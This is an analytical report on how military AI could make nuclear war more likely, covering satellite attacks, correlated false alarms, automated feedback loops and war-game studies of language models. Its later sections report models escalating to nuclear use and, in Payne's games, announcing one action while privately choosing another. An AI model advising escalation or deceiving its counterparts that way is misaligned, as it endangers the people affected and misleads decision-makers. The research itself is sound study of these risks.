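The DF-26 can also strike ships, so an American commander who wants to protect an aircraft carrier has a good reason to destroy DF-26 launchers. Suppose 40 launchers are in the area and eight of them carry nuclear warheads. If American forces destroy five at random, the chance that at least one is nuclear-armed is 69%. If better software helps them find and destroy ten, the chance rises to 92%. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but the Defense Intelligence Agency judges in *Nuclear Challenges* (2024) that Chinese strategy probably includes considering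 a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatens the viability of its nuclear forces.

Image recognition can solve only part of this problem. China's older DF-21 comes in separate nuclear and conventional versions. One nuclear version travels in a flat-topped canister on an articulated lorry, while the conventional ones have a longer nose and travel on a one-piece vehicle. A model could learn to tell these apart. The DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead inside the same missile, so even a perfect photograph of the launcher may not show which one is fitted. Software could look for indirect signs, such as extra guards, but China could post those around conventional missiles too.

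People made such mistakes long before AI. In 1962 the CIA spotted Soviet coastal cruise missiles in Cuba and wrongly judged them to be conventional. About 80 had nuclear warheads, so American invasion planners seriously underestimated the island's defences. In 1973 the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, which helped prompt an American nuclear alert.

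### An attack on a shared satellite, step by step

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a conventional war over an island.

1. B has a satellite that detects the heat of missile launches. It warns B of nuclear attack and also tells B's missile defences where to look for A's conventional missiles.
2. B shoots down most of the missiles that A fires at the island's ports. A's planners use an AI system to rank the parts of B's defences by how much each loss would weaken them. The satellite comes first. The data contain nothing about its nuclear role, and the planners are in a hurry.
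3. A's cyber unit, also with help from AI, disables the satellite. Nobody dies, and A considers this more restrained than bombing radars on B's territory.
4. B's operators stop receiving data. At first they cannot tell an attack from a technical fault. When they find signs of an intruder, the signs show what A did but not why.
5. B has also lost a way to check other alarms. In three of the four false alarms described in PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers decided not to respond because early-warning satellites showed no sign of a massive attack.
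6. B's leaders have to guess A's intentions. As a precaution, they send mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases.
7. A detects the missiles leaving and has to guess B's intentions in turn.

The danger of the fifth step depends on B's nuclear posture. B can wait out a gap in its warning if it plans to absorb an attack before retaliating, but the gap threatens its whole plan if it intends to launch on warning. China is moving towards launch on warning. According to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars then probably confirm the alert. Acton warned in 2019 that such a change could lead Beijing to fear losing its nuclear forces if the United States attacked shared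 warning systems. Russia relies heavily on radar, and Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) raises the possibility of Moscow mistaking the disruption of a radar for the prelude to a nuclear attack.

A hypothetical example illustrates B's guess in the sixth step. Suppose that in ten of 1,000 wars like this one, A is planning a nuclear strike, and that in nine of those ten it disables the satellite first. In the other 990 wars, A has only conventional aims but still disables the satellite 10% of the time, or in 99 wars. B therefore loses the satellite in 108 wars, nine of which involve a planned nuclear strike, so it should put the chance that A is planning one at about 8%. This result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which B can only estimate.

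| How often B expects A to disable the satellite in a purely conventional war | B's estimate of the chance that A is planning a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 1.5% |
| 10% | about 8% |
| 2% | about 31% |

If A's officers regard attacks on satellites as routine, they will expect B to reason as in the first row. But if B regards such attacks as almost unthinkable, it will reason as in the last row, and A will badly underestimate B's alarm even though neither side has made a logical error.

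Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate this risk because they believe escalation would be deliberate. Leaders who believe this are also more likely to assume that A knew exactly what the satellite was for.

### No shared thresholds in space and cyberspace

On land, both sides usually know that an armoured column crossing a border is an act of war. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, argues that states have no comparable baseline for many operations in space and cyberspace. If one state moves a spacecraft close to a satellite that serves another's nuclear and conventional forces without notice, the two states may judge the seriousness of the act quite differently, as may ministries within one government. Small cyber incidents that each seem tolerable might also add up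 over time to something a government regards as a use of force.

Temporary attacks make thresholds even less clear. The Pentagon reports that China has many lasers and jammers that can disrupt satellites without destroying them, and thinks the Chinese military probably values lasers as a flexible way to control escalation. An attacker has that control because it can switch the weapon off, but the operators of a blinded warning satellite do not know when the attack will end, and a nuclear missile can arrive in less than an hour.

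The effects can also spread beyond the intended target. On 24 February 2022, in the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack hit the American company Viasat's satellite network. Wan thinks the target was probably the Ukrainian military's satellite communications. The attack also disabled modems elsewhere in Europe, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The case is evidence that military operations can harm bystanders, but it isn't evidence of nuclear danger, because the network carried commercial communications and was not a nuclear warning system. Wan adds that other cyber operations during the war have affected satellite infrastructure and triggered false missile alarms.

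Rebecca Hersman argues in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that a conflict could jump suddenly from a level below conventional war to a strategic one. She compares this to a wormhole, a hypothetical shortcut between distant parts of space. Strategists have traditionally pictured escalation as a ladder, which gives governments time to stop between rungs. The satellite attack would fit Hersman's description, because A thinks it has chosen one of its mildest options while B has lost part of its nuclear warning. Such a jump is a rare possibility, since most cyber operations come nowhere near causing one, but a government might not see it coming.

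### What AI adds

Shared satellites, ambiguous missiles and secrecy about both were dangerous before AI. A could have picked the satellite from a paper list of targets, and B would have had to make the same guess. AI can make the danger worse in three ways.

Military AI can find more targets. In the numerical example, suppose B loses a warning radar as well as the satellite, and B thinks A would attack each independently, with a 10% chance in a conventional war and a 90% chance before a nuclear strike. B's estimate that A is planning a nuclear strike rises from 8% to 45%. If B knew that A's software always proposes the two targets together, the second loss would add no information and the estimate would stay at 8%, but B is unlikely to know how A's software works.

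AI can also speed up the attack. When an operation takes months of staff work, a lawyer or a nuclear specialist may have time to notice what else the satellite does. If software shortens that work to days, someone has to deliberately build that check into the process. On B's side, a second system may fail before investigators have explained the first failure.

Finally, AI can make an attacker's intentions harder to read. Victims already have trouble telling spying from preparation for an attack, as Acton and colleagues warned in 2018, and the Pentagon thinks China has entered the networks of American space and defence organisations for both purposes. If an AI agent chooses its own steps, even the attacker's commanders may not know everything it has touched. Shanahan expects that keeping advanced agents from doing forbidden things will be much harder than directing them towards a task. For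 example, an agent told to stay out of nuclear networks can obey only if it can recognise one.

An AI model that can break into ordinary software would not necessarily put nuclear command at risk, because it may have no way to reach a nuclear network. But in a crisis, an officer who expects AI-assisted attacks may be quicker to suspect one when a warning system fails for some ordinary reason.

AI can also help the defender, for instance by letting B's operators recognise a technical fault sooner. In 2019 Acton thought the balance in cyberspace might shift towards defence, which would reduce the danger of incidental attacks, but expected technology overall to increase the risk.

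### Restraint, isolation and deliberate entanglement

One reason to doubt the argument is that states have long avoided such targets. *On the Radar* notes that attacks on strategic warning and communications systems used to be considered off-limits in conventional conflicts. Leaders can understand the danger without a theory of entanglement, and American officials complained to Ukraine soon after the strike on Armavir.

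This restraint looks weaker than it did. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian attack damaged a large American-made early-warning radar in Qatar, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. In April, The Aviationist (2026) described photographs that suggested more damage than satellite images had shown. Related radars in the United States, Greenland and Britain provide strategic early warning. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Washington had no reason to mistake the attack for the start of an Iranian nuclear strike. Iran, like Ukraine, may have felt free to hit such a target for that reason. The Iranian and Ukrainian attacks are therefore better evidence that warning radars are vulnerable than that nuclear-armed states would attack each other's radars.

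Another objection is that nuclear networks are partly isolated from others. In 2016, a system that coordinated American nuclear forces still ran on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks, which few hackers could have reached from the internet. Acton notes, however, that digitisation is opening nuclear command to cyber interference. Isolation also protects some functions better than others. A separate line can carry a launch order safely, but it cannot replace the data from a warning satellite that nuclear and conventional forces share. Isolation is therefore a strong answer to the fear that hackers will launch missiles, but a much weaker one to the fear that they will blind or confuse decision-makers.

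Some states may also want their forces entangled. Acton and colleagues suggest that China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional forces, because mixing them might deter American attacks on the conventional ones. The Pentagon similarly thinks that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to discourage outside involvement in a conventional war. Entanglement can have other causes, though. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out that states had various reasons for placing nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War. Separating them can also be expensive, which is probably a large obstacle for Russia.

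Deliberate entanglement can reduce the overall chance of nuclear use if it deters enough attacks. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would attack a purely conventional missile brigade during a war, and a 1% chance that such an attack would lead to nuclear use. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.6%. If adding nuclear missiles to the brigade raises the 1% to 10%, the chance of an attack has to fall below 6% for nuclear use to become less likely. Such a large reduction would be hard to achieve once a war has begun and the brigade's missiles are sinking ships.

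For systems with both nuclear and conventional roles to deter an attack, the attacker also has to know about both roles in advance. China has said publicly that the DF-26 missile has both, so American planners can take that into account. China and Russia reveal much less about their command networks. If an attacker doesn't know that a satellite provides warning of nuclear attack, that role can't deter the attacker from disabling it.

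## Shorter decision times and errors that spread between connected systems

Military AI could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody attacked a warning satellite, because leaders might have too little time to judge a warning, or several warnings might be wrong for the same reason. These dangers need different remedies, though writers often treat them as one. Ten extra minutes will not help a president whose screens all repeat the same mistake. Separate sensors could reveal the mistake, but only if the president has time to consult them.

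### From faster war to hastier nuclear decisions

The argument about speed has four steps:

1. AI makes conventional war faster.
2. Leaders fear that they could lose their nuclear forces, or the means of commanding them, before they can decide what to do.
3. They prepare to launch on warning, or they give officers in the field the authority to launch.
4. Both measures make a mistaken launch more likely.

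Armed forces almost certainly want speed. The former Pentagon official Bob Work spoke of operating at "machine speed", and Horowitz expects militaries to pursue it with software that recognises patterns, coordinates forces and advises commanders. Software shortens planning much more than it shortens a missile's flight or a ship's voyage, but a side that plans in minutes may still overwhelm one that takes hours.

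It is less clear that faster conventional war should make leaders fear for their nuclear weapons. Horowitz points out that plans for nuclear use often start from a conventional war that is going badly, so planners have already allowed for decisions made quickly and under stress. A country with a missile submarine at sea could lose its surface fleet in an afternoon and still retaliate a week later. Horowitz accepts that entangled conventional and nuclear networks complicate this argument, because a fast conventional attack could also hit nuclear command.

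Frightened leaders could build spare command posts or more submarines, but that takes years. Delegation needs only new orders, and launch on warning needs only those and working sensors, so both may appeal to a government in a hurry. Governments that doubt their ability to retaliate are more likely to take such risks, so Horowitz thinks North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than the United States. But leaders generally dislike arrangements that take decisions about escalation away from them.

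The last step is the hardest to dispute. Under launch on warning, a state has only minutes to discover that an alarm is false. If it waited instead, the false alarm would end harmlessly when no warheads arrived. Delegating launch authority increases the number of people who can launch by mistake. If ten commanders can each launch, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 1%.

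### When faster warning gives leaders more time

AI could also give leaders more time to decide by detecting and analysing a launch faster. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting and analysing the launch takes 8 minutes, gathering the leaders takes 4, and sending the order and firing takes 8. That leaves 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and analysis to 3 minutes, leaders have 15. But if a nearby submarine fires a missile that lands in 10 minutes, even instant detection and analysis would not leave enough time, because gathering the leaders, sending the order and firing take 12.

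The Soviet Union gained warning time in a similar way. Its ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). In 1983 the Soviet Union added satellites designed to detect the heat of a launch, to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. The satellites also introduced a new source of error, and that September they produced the false alarm that Petrov faced.

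Leaders may also waste the time AI saves them. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. Officers who distrust software that works well might use the saved time to repeat its analysis by hand.

Better warning helps most in a country that already plans to launch on warning, but it can do harm in a country that plans to wait by making launch on warning possible for the first time, as new satellites and radars are doing for China.

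### Perimeter and delegation by machine

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear decision. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts that Horowitz summarises, the system would check for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send them the launch order by communication rocket, but people would still have to carry out the order. The American system for transmitting launch orders also automated their delivery, but only after a person had activated it.

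Perimeter's effect on stability is also uncertain. Leaders who trust such a system to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But its two conditions, signs of an attack and silence from the General Staff, are weaker safeguards than they look because one event could cause both. For example, a heavy conventional strike on Moscow might set off the sensors and cut the telephone lines.

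Deploying uncrewed nuclear weapons would delegate still more to machines. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. Horowitz notes that such endurance might make retaliation more reliable for a country with few weapons, but expects most governments to avoid anything that weakens their control. The United States chose not to develop an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber.

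### Two alarms with one cause

Suppose a country has warning satellites and warning radars, and each system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the causes are independent, both systems will raise a false alarm on the same day once in 1 million days (1,000 × 1,000) on average, or about once in 2,700 years.

Now suppose the country uses a fusion layer, an AI model that combines the data from both systems into one picture. Each system still raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, but a flaw in the model makes one in ten of these alarms appear in both. A joint false alarm then happens on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly separate systems fail together because of something they share.

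The flaw also makes a second alarm weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and both systems would detect it. Over 10 million days, the satellites would detect 100 real attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so a satellite alarm alone would be real about 1% of the time. If the systems were separate, both would give false alarms on only 10 of those days, so 100 of the 110 joint alarms would be real. The shared flaw would raise the number of days with joint false alarms to 1,000, so only 100 of 1,100 joint alarms would be real.

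| | Separate systems | Shared fusion layer |
|---|---|---|
| Both raise a false alarm on the same day | Once in about 2,700 years | Once in about 27 years |
| Chance that an attack is real after one alarm | About 1% | About 1% |
| Chance that an attack is real after two alarms | About 91% | About 9% |

An officer who wrongly believed the systems were separate would be about ten times too confident. Political tension makes this worse. In case studies that include the 1983 alarm, Chatham House stresses the importance of relations calm enough to keep uncertainty within acceptable limits. If leaders already saw a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that day, a single alarm would raise it to about 91%, and they might not wait for a second alarm.

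A fusion layer can link satellite and radar alarms. Real launches produce both heat and radar echoes, so after a satellite reports heat, the model may lower the threshold at which it classifies a faint echo as a warhead. This helps it find real missiles, but it also makes a false satellite alarm more likely to be followed by a false radar confirmation. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks could fail in the same situations even without exchanging data. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect such correlated failures in many fields if a few similar models underlie most AI agents.

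People who rely on the same source can also mislead each other. In 1979, computer errors caused several American headquarters to receive false warnings of a large Soviet missile attack. Their agreement was not evidence of a real attack because the warnings came from the same source.

Testing the satellites and radars separately would not reveal the flaw in the fusion layer, because neither system's false-alarm rate has changed. Operating them together might not reveal it either. If a joint false alarm happens once every 27 years on average, there is a 69% chance of seeing none in the first ten years.

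Fusion could still be worthwhile if it removed enough errors. If comparing the sensors cut each system's false alarms to one day in 100,000, joint false alarms would again occur only once in 2,700 years, even with the shared flaw. Operators would also face far fewer alarms overall.

Errors can grow as well as spread. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles and tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That model is now old, but even a 1% loss at each step would add up to about 8% over eight steps.

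### What stopped the 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches that had not happened, all from one cause. Forden and colleagues think that the sun, an American missile base in Montana and a Soviet satellite had lined up, so that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. As more clouds caught the light, the computer reported more launches. The display rated the first report as highly reliable and later changed from "launch" to "missile attack", according to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Because all five reports came from the same dazzled sensor, they were hardly better evidence than a single report.

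Petrov had two checks that did not depend on the satellite. He had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. An officer who sees only the output of a fusion layer, or who trusts it too readily (automation bias), would lack such checks. But a real attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres, and Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would dismiss it.

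Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the technical account, disagrees. He told Korducki that alerts went up the chain of command automatically, that false alarms were fairly common, and that Soviet leaders would have fired only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on their territory. His explanation is more specific about Soviet procedure, and it makes the incident better evidence for the value of layers of separate checks than for the power of one officer. However, procedure is an imperfect guide to what frightened leaders would have done if the officer on duty had confirmed an attack.

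The Soviet fix was also an independent check. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, to watch the American missile fields from two very different angles. Reflected sunlight could then interfere with one satellite but not both at once. A second satellite next to the first would have reported the same false launches.

### AI in warning and communications

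American missile-warning systems already rely on rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. Human operators then validate the result. Planners have traditionally preferred rule-based programs for nuclear systems because they are predictable and specialists can check how they reach their results.

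Newer software combines data from more sources. NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, uses a program called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. NORAD previously kept these data in separate systems and could not view them together. Operators can now assess threats faster, but Mishra and Reiner do not report how often one error affects several feeds, the most important figure for assessing common-mode failure.

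For communications, the primer describes software that searches diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. It also describes expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge to a problem and can improve the flow of information. Mishra and Reiner count shorter decision timelines among the benefits of expert systems. Faster staff work could leave leaders more time to think, but shorter timelines are dangerous if leaders simply decide sooner.

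Mishra and Reiner also name a shortage of military training data as an obstacle. The shortage is extreme for nuclear warning because no large dataset of nuclear attacks exists. Horowitz concludes that developers would have to train warning models on simulated attacks. Developers do have real data on missile tests and natural events. By 2000, Russia had gathered what Forden and colleagues called an "enviable database" of natural phenomena. Such records help developers measure how often a model raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss a real attack, especially one designed to fool it.

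Simulations include only what their designers think of. The Soviet designers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to reduce the effect of sunlight, but at the autumn equinox that angle helped clouds reflect sunlight toward the satellite.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says AI could improve how semi-automated warning systems process, verify and present information. At the Pentagon, however, nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to Scharre and Depp (2026) in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, though work continues on the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that even this integration has outpaced the safeguards.

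### Automated forces that react to each other

Errors can also spread between opponents. In a feedback loop, one side's automated response triggers the other side's, which triggers another from the first. In an arms race with yearly budgets, governments have six years to notice six rounds of growing responses, but they would have only one minute if each response took ten seconds.

The usual evidence comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times the previous day's level. According to later studies cited by Hammond and colleagues, high-frequency trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

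Some writers fear a military equivalent, a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this literature but finds that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to change how people perceive the risk of escalation. However, a fast loop could begin before anyone had formed a view of the risk.

Most military loops would be slower and would stop sooner than loops between trading programs, which exchange only data, because weapons have to cross distances and ships run out of missiles. Nuclear weapons also stay outside the loop as long as people must authorise their use. A clash between drones could then lead to nuclear war only by affecting leaders' decisions.

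Other differences make war more dangerous than trading. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, as happened in 2010, but no authority can halt two opposing armed forces. Unlike a fall in prices, the loss of a ship also can't be reversed. The comparison with trading fits best in cyber and electronic warfare, where physical limits matter least. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, argued in 2020 that defenders in these fields have to let machines react on their own because waiting for human decisions would cause critical delays.

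War games provide more direct evidence, although their results depend on the players. In a game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans.

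After the blockade failed, Chinese submarines sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting the submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew.

This sequence is better evidence of misunderstanding than of machine speed. The Americans had time to puzzle over the blockade, and the side that relied mainly on human judgement decided to sink the submarine. RAND concluded that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting than when the roles were reversed. In the game, however, the safer arrangement left the initiative to China.

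Later war games have been less informative about loops. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes one about a crisis in the South China Sea in which both the United States and China deployed large uncrewed forces. The game mainly produced advice on safety rules and did not measure how often such forces would clash. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, recounts a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which an AI-enabled defensive system made a crisis over Taiwan escalate out of control. The escalation was scripted, so it is evidence of what specialists fear rather than of how such systems behave.

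Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the danger has already occurred in practice. Such a near-war would support the argument about loops only if automated systems had reacted to each other. If people had instead misread one system's output, it would show the danger of error rather than speed.

Clashes involving uncrewed systems do not have to escalate. In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea, and the two countries did not go to war over it. But people still decided how each side would respond.

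## Whether AI advice and automated threats lead to escalation

Leaders who let only humans make decisions about nuclear weapons may still ask software for advice. Much of the recent research on such advice concerns large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recount in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that the Pentagon tested five of these models on military planning in 2023, and that an Air Force colonel on the project thought the military could deploy one "in the very near term".

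### The first simulated wars

Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries, each with a short history and goals that sometimes clashed with those of its neighbours. On each of 14 simulated days, the model running a country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each game began with either no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each model ten times from each of these starting points.

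They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training, based on people's ratings of a model's answers, that teaches released models to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five models escalated early in the game, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation afterwards. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of GPT-4-Base's. GPT-4-Base gave this reason for one attack: "We have it! Let's use it."

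The study's average escalation scores are less informative than its nuclear attack rates. A country received 4 points for each act of posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack, so 15 acts of posturing counted as much as one nuclear attack. In the games that opened without a conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, largely because GPT-4 took about three times as many actions. But GPT-4 took no violent action in these games, while Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons.

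*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether users could restrain it. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation reduced the score by 57%. The instruction also reduced the number of nuclear actions in ten runs from about six in the original set-up to none.

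Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation is not a fixed trait of these models. But a model that becomes peaceful when a user asks for de-escalation may become aggressive when a user asks for bold options, a possibility the study did not test.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in longer games. In each game, models led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more nuclear weapons, and the other had the stronger conventional army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

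Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program showed them descriptions of the actions but not the numbers, from −95 to 1,000, that it used to rank them. To simulate accidents, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action, even a threat, with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

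The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the program turned a lesser choice into a larger attack.

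Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how GPT-5.2 played. It reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline.

No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks that Payne could follow up. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

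The rules and prompts explain some of the escalation. A model gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model could win by destroying cities. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In another, they were told that a country would lose its allies if it backed down. Human players might have escalated under these rules too, but Payne did not test any. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, including the one about striking first, so the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios.

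The rules cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the scenario about allies for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game.

### Conflicting figures in the press

Computer Weekly reported that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95% of the simulated crises. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), published by Payne's university, King's College London, used the same figure for signals and threats. Both accounts have some basis in the paper, which reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games and that at least one side reached the tactical level in 95%.

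Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave lower figures, about 75% for tactical weapons and about half for strategic threats. These are close to the rates per player rather than per game. The 21 games had 42 players, counting both copies when a model played itself. Based on the percentages in the table, 32 players (76%) reached the tactical level and 18 (43%) reached the level of strategic threats.

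Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) overstated the results when it reported that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. In more than a third of its games, GPT-5.2 did not reach the tactical level.

Even the paper's 95% may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon. The scale ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above a limited nuclear strike (450), so a count of everything at 450 or above can include a model that only made threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

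### Newer tests and human players

The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the danger, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

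The rates of under 2% and 95% differ partly because the studies counted different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a game of 31 decisions would have a 47% chance of at least one use. Payne's rules and prompts may explain much of the remaining gap. A real crisis also involves many decisions, so a low rate per answer could still mean a substantial risk over the whole crisis.

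The answers were also unstable. All five runs of a question about escalation gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, not just bias in the models. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

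The best comparison with people is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. They then had three older OpenAI models simulate teams of players in the same game, which offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no better at imitating people.

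The results of this study were mixed, although Payne cites it as showing that models are "significantly more aggressive" than people. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let an AI weapon select targets. The models were poor at imitating individuals, and a simulated team of pacifists behaved much like one of "aggressive sociopaths".

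None of these games had real stakes. War games with human players do not either, but those players at least know what they would lose in a real war. The games therefore cannot show how likely a model's advice would be to start a war. They are better at exposing weaknesses, such as answers that change with the wording or from one run to the next. A model that has those weaknesses in a simple game would probably still have them in a confusing crisis.

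### How an adviser can mislead

The models in most of these games acted as leaders, but a real decision-support system mostly advises people. Its descriptions, predictions and recommendations can each go wrong in a different way.

An accurate description can still mislead by omission. Suppose a model condenses 200 intelligence reports into one page for a president. The page includes the fact that a rival's missile launchers have left their bases but omits a report that the rival holds an exercise that same week every year. Every sentence on the page is true, so checking it for errors would not reveal the omission.

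Predictions based on a rival's usual behavior are likely to fail when that behavior changes, even if they are right most of the time. In Payne's games, more than half of each model's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move on the hidden scale. But Gemini predicted a milder move just before each of GPT-5.2's two largest attacks, having learned that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out.

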